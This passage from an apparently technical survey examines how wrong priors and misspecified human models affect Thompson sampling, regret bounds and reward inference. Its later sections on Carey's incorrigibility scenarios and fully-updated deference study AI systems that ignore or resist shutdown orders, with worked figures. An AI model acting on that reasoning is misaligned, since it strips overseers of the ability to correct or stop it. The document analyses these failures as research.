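A low prior probability for the exact truth also isn't always harmful. The uniform prior in Agrawal and Goyal's result gives almost no weight to any particular set of success rates, yet Thompson sampling does well with it. Liu and Li explain that this doesn't contradict their lower bounds, which assume no structure linking the hypotheses. When many similar hypotheses recommend the same action, their combined probability matters more than that of any one of them. If the designer split C into a thousand versions that put slightly different values on the recordings,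 the figure to divide by would still be close to 0.001. Liu and Li leave open how sensitive Thompson sampling is to the prior when hypotheses are linked in this way, and whether their upper bound extends to more than two hypotheses.

### Small errors in a population prior

When the prior describes a population, a designer can ask how much the agent loses on average because its prior differs slightly from the true one. Simchowitz and colleagues compare Thompson sampling under the wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one, and show that the difference in expected total reward is at most

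2H² × TV × B

Here H is the number of rounds with each user, TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. With 100 rounds, a B of 1 and a distance of 0.001, the loss is at most 20 out of a possible 100. With a distance of 0.005, the bound rises to 100, which is already the largest possible loss. In general, the bound is useful only if the distance is below 1/(2H).

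The proof imagines two agents, one with each prior, serving the same user. It has three steps:

- Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from its posterior. In any round, the two agents can therefore differ in their choice with a probability no greater than the distance between their posteriors.
- On average over the true prior, the distance between the posteriors is at most twice the distance between the priors.
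- If the agents never differ, they earn the same reward. If they do, the loss is at most B in each of the H rounds.

With a distance of 0.001, the chance that the agents diverge is at most 0.2% in each round and 20% over 100 rounds. A 20% chance of losing up to 100 gives the bound of 20.

The middle step holds only on average. Suppose one prior gives C a probability of 0.1% and the other gives it 0.2%. If the household then sends a message that is a thousand times as likely under C as under the alternatives, the posterior probabilities of C become 50% and 67%, and the distance between the two distributions grows from 0.001 to 0.17. Such messages are rare when C is rare, which keeps the average distance small.

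Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about H² × TV / 2 when B is 1, so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a factor of about four. Their construction works only when there are many more actions than rounds and the TV distance is far below 1/H.

They then consider a system that learns its prior from earlier users. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and the actions' values are independent, the number of earlier users it needs grows roughly with K²/TV², where K is the number of actions. For normally distributed values that may be correlated, their guarantee requires a number that grows with K⁴/TV². To keep the bound at a fixed share of the horizon H, the distance TV must shrink in proportion to 1/H, so a service that doubles the length of its sessions needs about four times as many earlier users.

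These guarantees average over a "true prior", so they apply to the population as a whole and not to any particular user. If a single value function θ is true, the distance is 1 − p(θ), which in the folder example is 0.1 under A and 0.999 under C. Under A, the actions in that one-round example differ in value by 1, so the bound is 0.2, and Thompson sampling loses 0.1. Under C, they differ by 500, so the bound is 999, although the agent cannot lose more than 500.

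### A shorter route when there are few actions

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound whose penalty grows with the number of rounds rather than with the square of that number. The paper studies systems that use a sequence model to predict the results of their actions, and treats Thompson sampling with a wrong prior as a special case.

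An agent with a given prior has a fixed regret under each hypothesis. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each regret lies between 0 and T, so averaging the regrets with the true prior's weights instead of the agent's changes the result by at most T × TV. The ordinary bound for Thompson sampling applies under the agent's own prior, so the total regret averaged over the true prior is at most that bound plus T × TV.

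With two actions and 100 rounds, the ordinary bound is about 8.3. At a distance of 0.005, where Simchowitz and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee, the new total is 8.8. With a thousand actions, the ordinary bound already exceeds 100, so this approach fails. This is consistent with the lower bound, which requires many more actions than rounds.

Cai and colleagues state their result with KL divergence because developers train sequence models to reduce a closely related error. The penalty per round is √(KL/2), where KL measures how far the true prior departs from the agent's, added up over the actions. If a single value function is true and the agent's prior gives it probability p, KL is ln(1/p). The penalty reaches 1, the most an agent can lose in a round, when p falls to about 14%. The formula therefore gives no guarantee for a prior that assigns the true values a probability of 10%.

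### When the loss never fades

The penalty per round does not shrink over time, and Cai and colleagues give an example in which the actual loss also persists. Safe actions succeed half the time. Risky actions are equally likely to have a success rate of 75% or 25%, but the agent's prior gives the higher rate a probability of only 1/T².

Suppose there is one safe action and one risky one, and T is 1,000 rounds. In each round, the agent tries the risky action with a probability of one in a million, so the chance that it ever tries it is at most one in a thousand. In half of cases, the risky action is the good one, and the agent loses 0.25 in almost every round. The average loss is about 0.125 per round, or 125 in total. The loss per round would be the same for a larger T, because the construction makes the prior more extreme as T grows.

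If the prior stayed fixed at one in a million while the number of rounds grew, the agent would eventually learn. It would wait about a million rounds before first trying the risky action, and each success would then triple the odds that the action is good. Cai and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile two sets of results that seem to conflict. The reassuring theorems about Thompson sampling hold the problem fixed as the number of rounds grows, while the alarming ones are about the hardest problem for each number of rounds.

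The same tendency to avoid unlikely actions makes a good prior valuable. If a correct prior gives an action less than a 1/T chance of being best, Thompson sampling tries it less than once on average over T rounds. Cai and colleagues prove that regret then depends mainly on how many actions remain plausible. Suppose a news service has 1,000 articles, and their headlines leave only ten that could plausibly be best. Over a million rounds, the regret bound falls from about 59,000 to about 6,900. An agent that ignored its prior to test every article would lose most of that gain.

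### Overturning a confident mistake

A prior can be accurate for a population and confidently wrong about one member of it. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, study this problem for chemotherapy, where a model fitted to many patients recommends a dose for the next one. They prove a lower bound on the regret that builds up before the agent has identified the best action:

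regret ≥ [(1 − δ)L + 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) − 1] / [4 ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ))]

L is the natural logarithm of the prior odds in favour of the wrong action over the right one, δ is the error rate the designer will accept in identifying the best action, and Δ is the gap in success rates. The bound applies to any agent that is at least as likely to choose one action as another whenever its posterior makes the first at least as likely as the second to be best.

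Their example has eight doses. The prior gives one wrong dose a probability of 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 equally among the remaining seven. The odds favoring that dose over the right one are then 28 to 1, and L is 3.33. With a gap of 0.2 and 99% confidence, the regret is at least 6.02, or about 30 poor choices. With 90% confidence, it is about 15 poor choices. A course of treatment has 12 cycles, so it would end before the agent reached either confidence level.

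The wrong prior accounts for only a third of those 30 choices. If the agent had started with even odds, the formula would still give about 20, because the agent would need evidence to become 99% sure. The minimum grows slowly as the agent's initial confidence in the wrong dose increases. It is about 47 poor choices at a probability of 0.999 and about 68 at 0.999999.

These figures grow with ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the best dose, while Liu and Li's bound grows with √(1/p). The table compares the two rates, with 1/p for reference.

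| Prior probability of the truth | ln(1/p) | √(1/p) | 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 32 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The results differ mainly because Shufaro and colleagues keep the gap between the actions fixed, while Liu and Li choose it to suit the horizon. With a fixed gap, each outcome can multiply the odds by only a limited factor, so the evidence needed to overturn the prior grows with the logarithm of the odds. Liu and Li's gap is about the most damaging one for a given T and p, because a larger gap would make each mistake more harmful but quicker to correct, and with a smaller one mistakes would do little harm.

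The loss also depends on how much the agent learns from the action it wrongly prefers. The logarithmic figure is a minimum, and an agent comes close to it only if it learns something from nearly every choice, as when a blood test reveals that the usual dose is too low. In Liu and Li's hard case, the preferred action reveals nothing, just as always playing the family's usual music doesn't show an assistant whether they would enjoy something else more. With a fixed gap Δ, Thompson sampling would then need roughly 1/(pΔ²) rounds to learn the truth and would lose roughly 1/(pΔ) in the meantime, which grows even faster than √(1/p) as p shrinks.

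### Small and zero probabilities

As p approaches zero, every bound that depends on p grows without limit. In practice, a small probability delays learning and a zero probability prevents it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes this difference in a model of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agent counts how often people reward each choice in each situation and adjusts its behaviour to match. It starts from a Beta prior, which acts like imaginary past observations. With enough experience, its choices converge on the frequencies that people reward.

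Suppose the prior is worth 100 imaginary observations, only one of which favoured the task, and people actually reward the task 80% of the time. After 100 real observations, the agent chooses the task with probability 81/200, or about 40%. If the prior were worth 10,000 observations, still with only one in favour, the same 100 real observations would raise the probability to only 0.8%, and reaching 40% would take about 10,000 real observations. Brennan and colleagues treat an absolute prohibition as the limit of ever stronger priors, so no amount of later experience can undo it, even if the prohibition was a mistake.

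They do not conclude that designers should avoid prohibitions. If a single violation could end a deployment, a rule that the agent can unlearn may be too weak. But assigning zero probability makes any mistake in the rule permanent. A designer may accept this risk deliberately, or take it unknowingly by leaving a value hypothesis off the list.

Total variation distance doesn't capture this difference. Lowering C's probability from 0.1% to zero changes the prior by 0.001, the same as raising it to 0.2%. For 100 rounds and a B of 1, Simchowitz and colleagues' bound therefore allows an average loss of up to 20 in either case. But an agent that gives C zero probability can never learn the values of households that hold C. KL divergence captures the omission, because it becomes infinite when the agent's prior gives zero probability to something that has a positive probability under the true prior.

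### Wrong beliefs in simulation

The bounds describe worst cases, and simulations show how much harm an ordinary error does. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a ride-hailing service with eight drivers. Each driver has a hidden rule for accepting trips, such as avoiding long ones or staying near home, and there are 16 possible combinations of rules. The dispatcher sees only which offers each driver accepts or declines. Shi and colleagues replayed saved situations from ten simulated runs and changed only the dispatcher's beliefs about the drivers.

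| Dispatcher's beliefs | Utility | Offers that drivers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The drivers' true rules | 38.92 | 82.2% |
| Learned from each driver's behaviour | 27.61 | 74.0% |
| All 16 combinations equally likely | 11.11 | 63.5% |
| Learned, but attached to the wrong drivers | 6.87 | 60.9% |

A dispatcher that simply sent the nearest driver scored 11.03, so the uniform prior, which scored 11.11, barely helped. Beliefs attached to the wrong driver scored 6.87, worse than having no information, even though they were as sharp as the correctly attached ones. More feedback would not have corrected them, because each driver's behaviour would have updated another driver's record. However, the scores have standard errors of about 10 to 12, so the difference between 6.87 and 11.11 is weak evidence on its own.

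A second experiment gives a more reassuring result. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, three to five simulated players all had the same one of four personas, but the system's prior treated their personas as independent. With three players, that prior puts only 6% of its weight on cases where all players share a persona, so its total variation distance from the true prior is 0.94. With five players, the distance is above 0.99. Simchowitz and colleagues' bound is useless at such distances. Yet in 14 of 15 settings, the system's regret over 100 episodes was at most 1.52 times that of a system with the correct prior, and it was often lower. In the remaining setting, the system with the correct prior had no regret and the one with the wrong prior had 0.22.

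The error did so little damage because it concerned only how the players were related. For each player considered alone, the prior correctly gave the true persona a probability of one in four, and the player's own behaviour was enough to identify it. The distance between priors therefore doesn't predict harm well unless we also know whether feedback can correct the error.

### Hedging across several priors

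A designer with several plausible priors can run an agent for each and use the results to choose between them. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) proposes a way to do this for any collection of learning algorithms, which could include copies of Thompson sampling with different priors. In each round, a supervising algorithm picks one learner, takes the action that learner recommends, and updates its own posterior with the result.

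To choose a learner, the supervisor draws a hypothesis from its posterior, works out how much each learner would have lost so far if that hypothesis were true, and picks the learner with the smallest total. Suppose the best action is worth 0.8 under the drawn hypothesis. One learner has had ten turns, and its actions are worth 6 in total under the same hypothesis, so its estimated loss is 10 × 0.8 − 6 = 2. Another has had three turns with actions worth 1.5 in total, so its estimated loss is 3 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.9. The supervisor picks the second learner, although its estimated loss per turn is higher, because it has had fewer turns in which to accumulate loss.

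Afshar and colleagues prove that the supervisor's Bayesian regret is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

d*M√T + √(MT)

Here d* measures how quickly the best available learner for an environment accumulates regret, in the environment where that regret grows fastest. The theorem assumes that the supervisor has the correct prior, so it does not show that hedging protects against a wrong one. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, in which a supervisor with a wrong prior recovered more easily when at least one of its learners had a good prior. Sharing data among the learners also improved the supervisor's performance.

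Mixing the priors is a simpler hedge, and its guarantee follows from the division at the start of this section. A designer can give M priors equal weight and run Thompson sampling on the mixture. It gives every hypothesis at least 1/M of the probability that any one prior gives it, so the Bayesian regret under each prior is at most M times the regret under the mixture. With ten priors, the bound weakens by at most a factor of ten, whichever prior is right. The mixture still gives zero probability to any hypothesis that all ten omit.

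Both hedges need time to work. The supervisor in Afshar and colleagues' method gives every learner one turn before it starts comparing them. If one learner's prior favours deleting the folder, the supervisor may delete the recordings in its first few rounds, before it has any evidence about which prior to trust.

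## Whether human feedback corrects a wrong prior

Theorists have proved that a Bayesian agent with enough human feedback, such as ratings, answers and objections, will reach much the same beliefs whichever prior it started from, provided that the prior gives the truth some weight, people respond differently under different value hypotheses, and its model of how people respond is correct. Under these conditions, a wrong prior only delays the agent. Many designers who doubt their prior expect feedback to correct it, but if any of the conditions fails, more feedback may leave the error in place or make it worse.

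### How quickly the truth wins

Shi and colleagues prove a version of the optimistic claim that includes a rate. Let p be the smallest probability that the prior gives to any hypothesis. After n responses from a person, the expected posterior probability of each false hypothesis is at most

e^(−ρn) / √p

The number ρ measures how well a response separates the hypotheses. For two hypotheses, we multiply the probabilities they give to each possible response, take the square root of each product, and add up the results. The total is 1 if both hypotheses give every response the same probability, and ρ is 1 minus the total in the least informative situation.

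Suppose an assistant repeatedly asks a household whether to save a file, and considers two hypotheses about the answers. Under the true hypothesis, the household says yes 80% of the time. Under the false one, it says yes 20% of the time. The total is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8, so ρ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the prior probability of the true hypothesis is one in a thousand, the bound on the false hypothesis's probability falls below 1% after 41 answers. If it is one in a million, this takes 58 answers.

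Each yes divides the odds in favour of the false hypothesis by four, and each no multiplies them by four. The average of these odds stays the same, because 0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 4 = 1. This is the martingale property that Liu and Li use. But the proof tracks the square root of the odds, whose average shrinks by a fifth with every answer, because 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

The bound requires every response to be at least slightly informative. For one set of 16 hypotheses, Shi and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.0012, so even from a uniform prior the bound takes about 5,000 responses to fall below 1%. They give their planner a bonus for actions whose rewards the hypotheses disagree about, to keep the agent from repeating an action that reveals nothing, as in Liu and Li's hard case. With the same 16 hypotheses, the bonus cut average regret six- to tenfold.

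### Feedback that fits every value function

Better questions do not help if every possible response is compatible with every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the agent has already watched long enough to predict the person perfectly. Even then, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

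The likelihood of some behaviour under a reward function R is therefore

P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(behaviour | R, planner) · P(planner), with the sum over all planners

This cannot be calculated until the designer assigns probabilities to the planners. A designer who hopes that feedback will correct one prior must therefore rely on another, the prior over planners, which behaviour alone cannot correct.

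For example, suppose a household answers "keep" every time an assistant asks about its files. The designer is 99% sure that people say what they want, and leaves a 1% chance that this household always says the opposite. The first answer multiplies the odds that the household values its files by 99. Later answers add nothing, because a sincere household that wants its files and a contrary one that wants them gone would both answer "keep" every time. If the prior odds were 1,000 to 1 that the household wanted the files gone, they fall to about 10 to 1 after the first answer and stay there.

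When many explanations fit a person's behaviour, a common remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and argue that preferring simple explanations does not help. One very short explanation is that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do at each moment. A third is that they want the opposite of what they do and always choose the worst option. Each is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account has to describe both what people value and how they go wrong. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in a realistic account also adds very little length. These arguments depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann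 make them only for languages they consider reasonable.

They conclude that designers need "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply. Most designers would willingly assume that people do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. This assumption rules out the most absurd explanations, but milder versions of the problem still arise in ordinary data collection.

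*BayesJudge* (2026) gives an example from comparisons of two answers, A and B. Let θ be a judge's preference for A and β the judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of choosing A are

A shown first: 2θ + 2β

B shown first: 2θ − 2β

Suppose a judge who always sees answer A first chooses it 73% of the time. The judge may prefer A or may simply favour the first answer. A million more comparisons in the same order would not show which, but comparisons with B first would. If the judge still chooses A 73% of the time, the preference is real, and if A's share drops to 27%, the whole effect was position bias. Designers can correct for this bias because they know what form it takes and can vary the order, but they have no such remedy for a bias they have not thought of.

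### When the human model is wrong

If the agent's model of human behaviour is wrong, its posterior usually settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to people's actual behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) traces this result to Berk (1966). That hypothesis may not be the true one, and further feedback makes the agent more confident in it.

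Small errors in the human model can be harmless. Shi and colleagues let η be the largest error in the logarithm of any probability the model gives to a response. If η is smaller than ρ, the posterior still concentrates on the truth, with ρ − η replacing ρ in the bound. An η of 0.1 means that every predicted probability is within about 10% of the true one. In the file example, the bound then falls below 1% after 81 answers instead of 41.

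Large errors can reverse the result. Suppose a programmer mixes up the labels, so that the human model swaps the responses expected under the true and false hypotheses. The posterior then converges on the false hypothesis just as fast as it would have converged on the true one. In the file example, this swap corresponds to an η of about 1.4. Shi and colleagues' result guarantees success below 0.2 and rules out any guarantee from 1.4 upwards, but it doesn't establish whether a guarantee is possible between those values.

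### What the person could have done instead

A more realistic error is to misjudge the person's options, which an agent has to make assumptions about when it treats feedback as a choice. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants the cup upright, but the controls are so difficult that even their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. The robot considers two reward functions, one that favours keeping the cup upright and one that favours spilling.

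Suppose the robot assumes that the person could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and uses Jeon and colleagues' choice formula with β = 5 and a reward that changes by one unit between no spill and a full one. A 75% spill is about 12 times as likely if the person likes spills as if they want the cup upright. One such demonstration makes the robot 92% sure that the person likes spills, starting from even odds, and three make it 99.9% sure. If the robot knew that the only options were 75% and 100%, one demonstration would make it 78% sure that the person wanted the cup upright.

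The wrong human model can also lead a robot with a good prior to the wrong conclusion. A robot that starts out 99% sure that the person wants the cup upright would consider the opposite more likely after two demonstrations. In this case the designer would have done better to ignore the feedback.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) tested the effect of a robot being wrong about a person's options, using four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person showed the robot the best route they could, and the robot inferred a reward function from it. The robot's prior was uniform and included the true reward function. The researchers varied which routes the person could show and which the robot thought they could show. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so it is negative when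 the error happens to help.

| Could the person show the best route? | Routes the robot thought the person could show | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of the person's routes and some others | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | All of the person's routes and some others | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Some of the person's routes and some others | 2.06 | 24.7 |

In the last row, the person's best route can be the worst one on the robot's list. In one case, the person chose the better of two poor routes, but every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava. The robot inferred that the person liked long walks and lava, when in fact the person disliked both.

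The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the robot's behaviour often did not suffer. Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel on average. This happens when the person would give the same feedback from either of two sets of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse. The harm from one mistake then equals the benefit from the other. A robot can also detect some errors. If a person does something that the robot's model of them rules out, the model must be wrong, and the robot can switch to a safe default.

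Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have many options, because this was less harmful on average in their randomly generated cases. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite, based on the worst case. They prove that a robot that overestimates a perfectly rational person's options can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. The better advice depends on whether people can usually do what they want, which is true when they choose between two visible answers but may not be when they struggle with a joystick.

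Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if the person with the coffee had only two options, tilting the cup or flipping it over, the robot would have at most a 29% chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead compares each demonstration with simpler and noisier versions of it. In a user study, it was better at inferring what people wanted than robots using existing methods.

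### Whether a better human model gives better values

No human model will be perfect, so designers need to know whether improving the model reliably improves the inferred reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two answers for an agent that picks the reward function that makes the data most likely.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the human model, in every situation and for every reward function, but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate reward functions. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact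 actions in the data set, making each of them the most likely action while very slightly different actions remain unlikely. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

Their positive result assumes that people's choices are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, meaning that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not bring vanilla back. Under this assumption,

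expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the error is at most 0.02, and halving the divergence halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails. But in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and data from real people, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward function.

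Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because a reward function with tiny values is close to its own negative even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and can be as large as 1.

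They prove that, by this measure, no human model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward is robust to even tiny errors in its predictions. Someone who barely prefers tea to coffee might choose tea 50.1% of the time. A small error could change this to 49.9% and reverse the inferred ranking. This example is less alarming than the theorem sounds, because someone with such a weak preference loses little by getting the wrong drink.

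Skalse and Abate's result about discounting is harder to dismiss. Suppose a plan gives someone a reward of 950 today and takes away 1,000 tomorrow. If they value tomorrow's rewards at 95% of today's, the plan is worth 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so they are indifferent. An agent that thinks the figure is 96% must explain the indifference with different rewards, perhaps 960 today instead of 950. If it later uses the correct 95%, it will value the plan at 10. With amounts a hundred times larger, the error would be 1,000, enough to outweigh many real preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5, and that the same applies to errors about how the person's actions change the world. An error in β, which describes how reliably people choose what is best, is harmless by their measure because it leaves the ranking of policies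 unchanged.

This disagreement comes partly from the difference between average and worst-case regret. Hong and colleagues average over data sets and situations and consider only the true reward function, while Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every reward function in the class. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their results might not hold for a narrower class that still contained the true reward function, such as one that excluded reward functions with huge gains and losses that nearly cancel.

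### People who are still learning

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out what an agent can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like. The agent sees only the person's choices, not how much they enjoyed each one.

One could assume that the person's average regret per choice eventually falls to zero. An assistant can then identify their favourite option simply by assuming it is whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person loses 50 units of reward over 1,000 films while discovering their taste, an assistant that copies their previous choice loses at most 51.

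But no method can guarantee learning the rest of the reward function. Once a viewer has settled on thrillers, their choices don't show whether they like comedies almost as much or hate them. An assistant can suggest a thriller, but it may have no basis for choosing another film when there are no thrillers left.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a better result for people whose estimates of their own rewards become accurate but who still choose somewhat at random. If such a viewer eventually picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and β is 1, the rewards differ by one unit. The agent can recover all such differences from long-run frequencies, once it fixes the rewards' total. It therefore learns more from someone who keeps making mistakes than from someone who stops, but it has to know β and the form of the mistakes.

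### When the agent chooses its own evidence

A wrong human model can do further damage when the agent's actions determine what evidence it sees. Dai and colleagues study Thompson sampling when none of the agent's hypotheses is true and the evidence depends on the action taken. They find three possible long-run patterns when there are two hypotheses that recommend different actions.

| What the evidence favours | Long-run result | Effect of the prior |
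|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis that recommended the action | The agent settles permanently on one hypothesis | Influences which one |
| The same hypothesis whichever action the agent takes | The agent settles on that hypothesis | None |
| The hypothesis that recommended the other action | The agent switches back and forth forever | None |

Dai and colleagues illustrate these patterns with a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. As a numerical example, suppose the firm thinks sales at price p are either 12 − p, in which case it would charge 6, or 8 − p, in which case it would charge 4. Actual sales are 12.5 − 1.5p, because customers are more sensitive to price than the firm believes. At a price of 6, the firm sells 3.5 units, which is closer to the 2 predicted by the second hypothesis than to the 6 predicted by the first. At a price of 4, it sells 6.5, which is closer to the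 first hypothesis's 8 than to the second's 4. Each price therefore produces evidence for the hypothesis that favors the other price, so the firm never settles on one. It charges each price half the time, although 4 earns 26 per round and 6 earns only 21.

If sales are instead 7.5 − 0.5p, the sales at each price favor the hypothesis under which that price is best. The firm eventually charges one price forever, and the prior and early luck determine which one, even with unlimited data. Starting from even odds, it has a 50% chance of getting stuck at 4, which earns 22 per round instead of 27.

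Adding more hypotheses may not free the agent from these traps, because it can still settle on hypotheses that recommend the wrong action. Dai and colleagues show that, under mild symmetry assumptions, the agent becomes less likely to switch endlessly among all the hypotheses as their number grows, and tends to settle on one or a few of them.

### An agent that stops listening

People who notice that an agent has learned the wrong values can try to switch it off. In the off-switch game, uncertainty about what people want gives the agent a reason to let them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove this reason. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name for assistance games, and an incorrigible system resists correction.

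In Carey's first scenario, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, and the system correctly treats 0 and 1 as equally likely. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

The faulty system estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. Feedback can teach it the value of θ, but this does not help because the error is in the formula. In 5% of cases the formula is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Even if the system chooses the best action whenever its formula is correct, the overall expected value is about −1.05.

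Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has committed to the risky action but before any harm occurs. The faulty system ignores the order because its expected value from continuing is still 2 or 54. If the designers hard-code obedience to the order, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown whenever the system doesn't take it. This strategy is worth 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

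Hard-coding obedience to a shutdown order fails if the faulty system can avoid situations in which the human can give the order. Rewarding the system generously for shutting down also fails, because a system with the correct formula would then shut down too and accomplish nothing. Giving the system exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing works if avoiding the shutdown button slightly reduces its expected reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it, for example by freeing up some hardware.

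The off-switch theorems assume that the system has the correct posterior, so they do not rule out these scenarios. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being free of errors. The scenarios show that a correct prior over a parameter does not protect against failure when the designer has misdescribed what the parameter means. They cannot show how often such failures would happen, because the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 are invented.

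### Fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a related argument that does not depend on a programming error. It criticises the work on assistance games at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour.

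Suppose an AI has three equally likely hypotheses about what people value and believes that people know which is right. Acting immediately on the best compromise among the hypotheses would be worth 2. Letting people shut it down and pursue their own values would be worth 5. If these were the only options, the AI would accept shutdown. But it could also keep running, watch people until it knew which hypothesis was right, and then act on that hypothesis far more effectively than they could. This might be worth 9. The AI therefore resists shutdown from the start, because it expects to learn which hypothesis is right.

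After learning everything it can from people, the AI has no reason to keep deferring to them. This is harmless if the posterior has concentrated on the correct hypothesis. But if none of the three hypotheses was correct, the AI is as hard to correct as one with a fixed wrong goal. Designers could try to keep it uncertain by making human behaviour uninformative about the hypotheses, but then the AI would have less reason to think people would do better without it.

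One reply is that this is not a strong objection to assistance games, because the AI in the example goes wrong only by giving the true values no probability, and any advocate would agree that its prior must give them some. If the prior includes the true values and the AI updates correctly, it refuses shutdown only when people would be better off by their own values if it kept running. If it refuses for any other reason, it has made a mistake about the facts, and more capable systems should make fewer such mistakes. On this view, the argument combines the familiar problem of a wrong prior with another familiar problem, the competitive disadvantage of building AI that puts accurate beliefs ahead of effective action.

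The reply correctly identifies the prior as the source of the problem, but giving the truth some probability is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann's agent can give every reward function some probability and still be unable to tell the true one from its opposite. Greater capability may not correct mistakes either, because what an AI counts as a mistake about human values depends on its own prior and its model of humans. A more capable AI with the same flawed assumptions may only reach the wrong conclusion sooner.

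The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks the two sides really disagree about whether designers can set the problem of the prior aside. Uncertainty about values does not make an AI accept correction once it has learned all it can, so designers still need a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many of the critics expect to fail to find one, because the prior will be wrong or the data will not identify human values. They want AI that accepts correction so that they don't have to succeed. Setting the problem of the prior aside therefore leaves out the case they care about most.

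Christiano accepts that uncertainty about values could be useful if AI systems remain far from having learned everything they can. As Christiano understands Russell's view, cognitive science might advance quickly enough for designers always to have an adequate model of human values, even if they can't build a perfect one. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a stopgap, or if AI automates much of the cognitive science. The plan would also require designers to replace the prior or the human model in systems already in use, and a system confident in its old values would have a reason to resist.

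## What heavy-tailed losses do to averaged and robust bounds

Many of the bounds above assume that losses have an upper limit, often 1 unit per round. Designers may not know such a limit for human values. If an action's loss is thousands or millions of times larger under a few value hypotheses than under the others, its average loss can be finite and still depend on probabilities too small for anyone to check.

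### A finite average with a tail nobody can check

Suppose the regret L of some action varies across value hypotheses, and that under the designer's prior

P(L > x) = x^(−1.5), for every x of at least 1

This is a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, a tail index of 1.5, a mean of 3 and infinite variance. It is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially as the values grow. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a similar distribution with 10,000 from a normal one. The normal draws spanned less than 10 units, while the heavy-tailed draws included values around 400.

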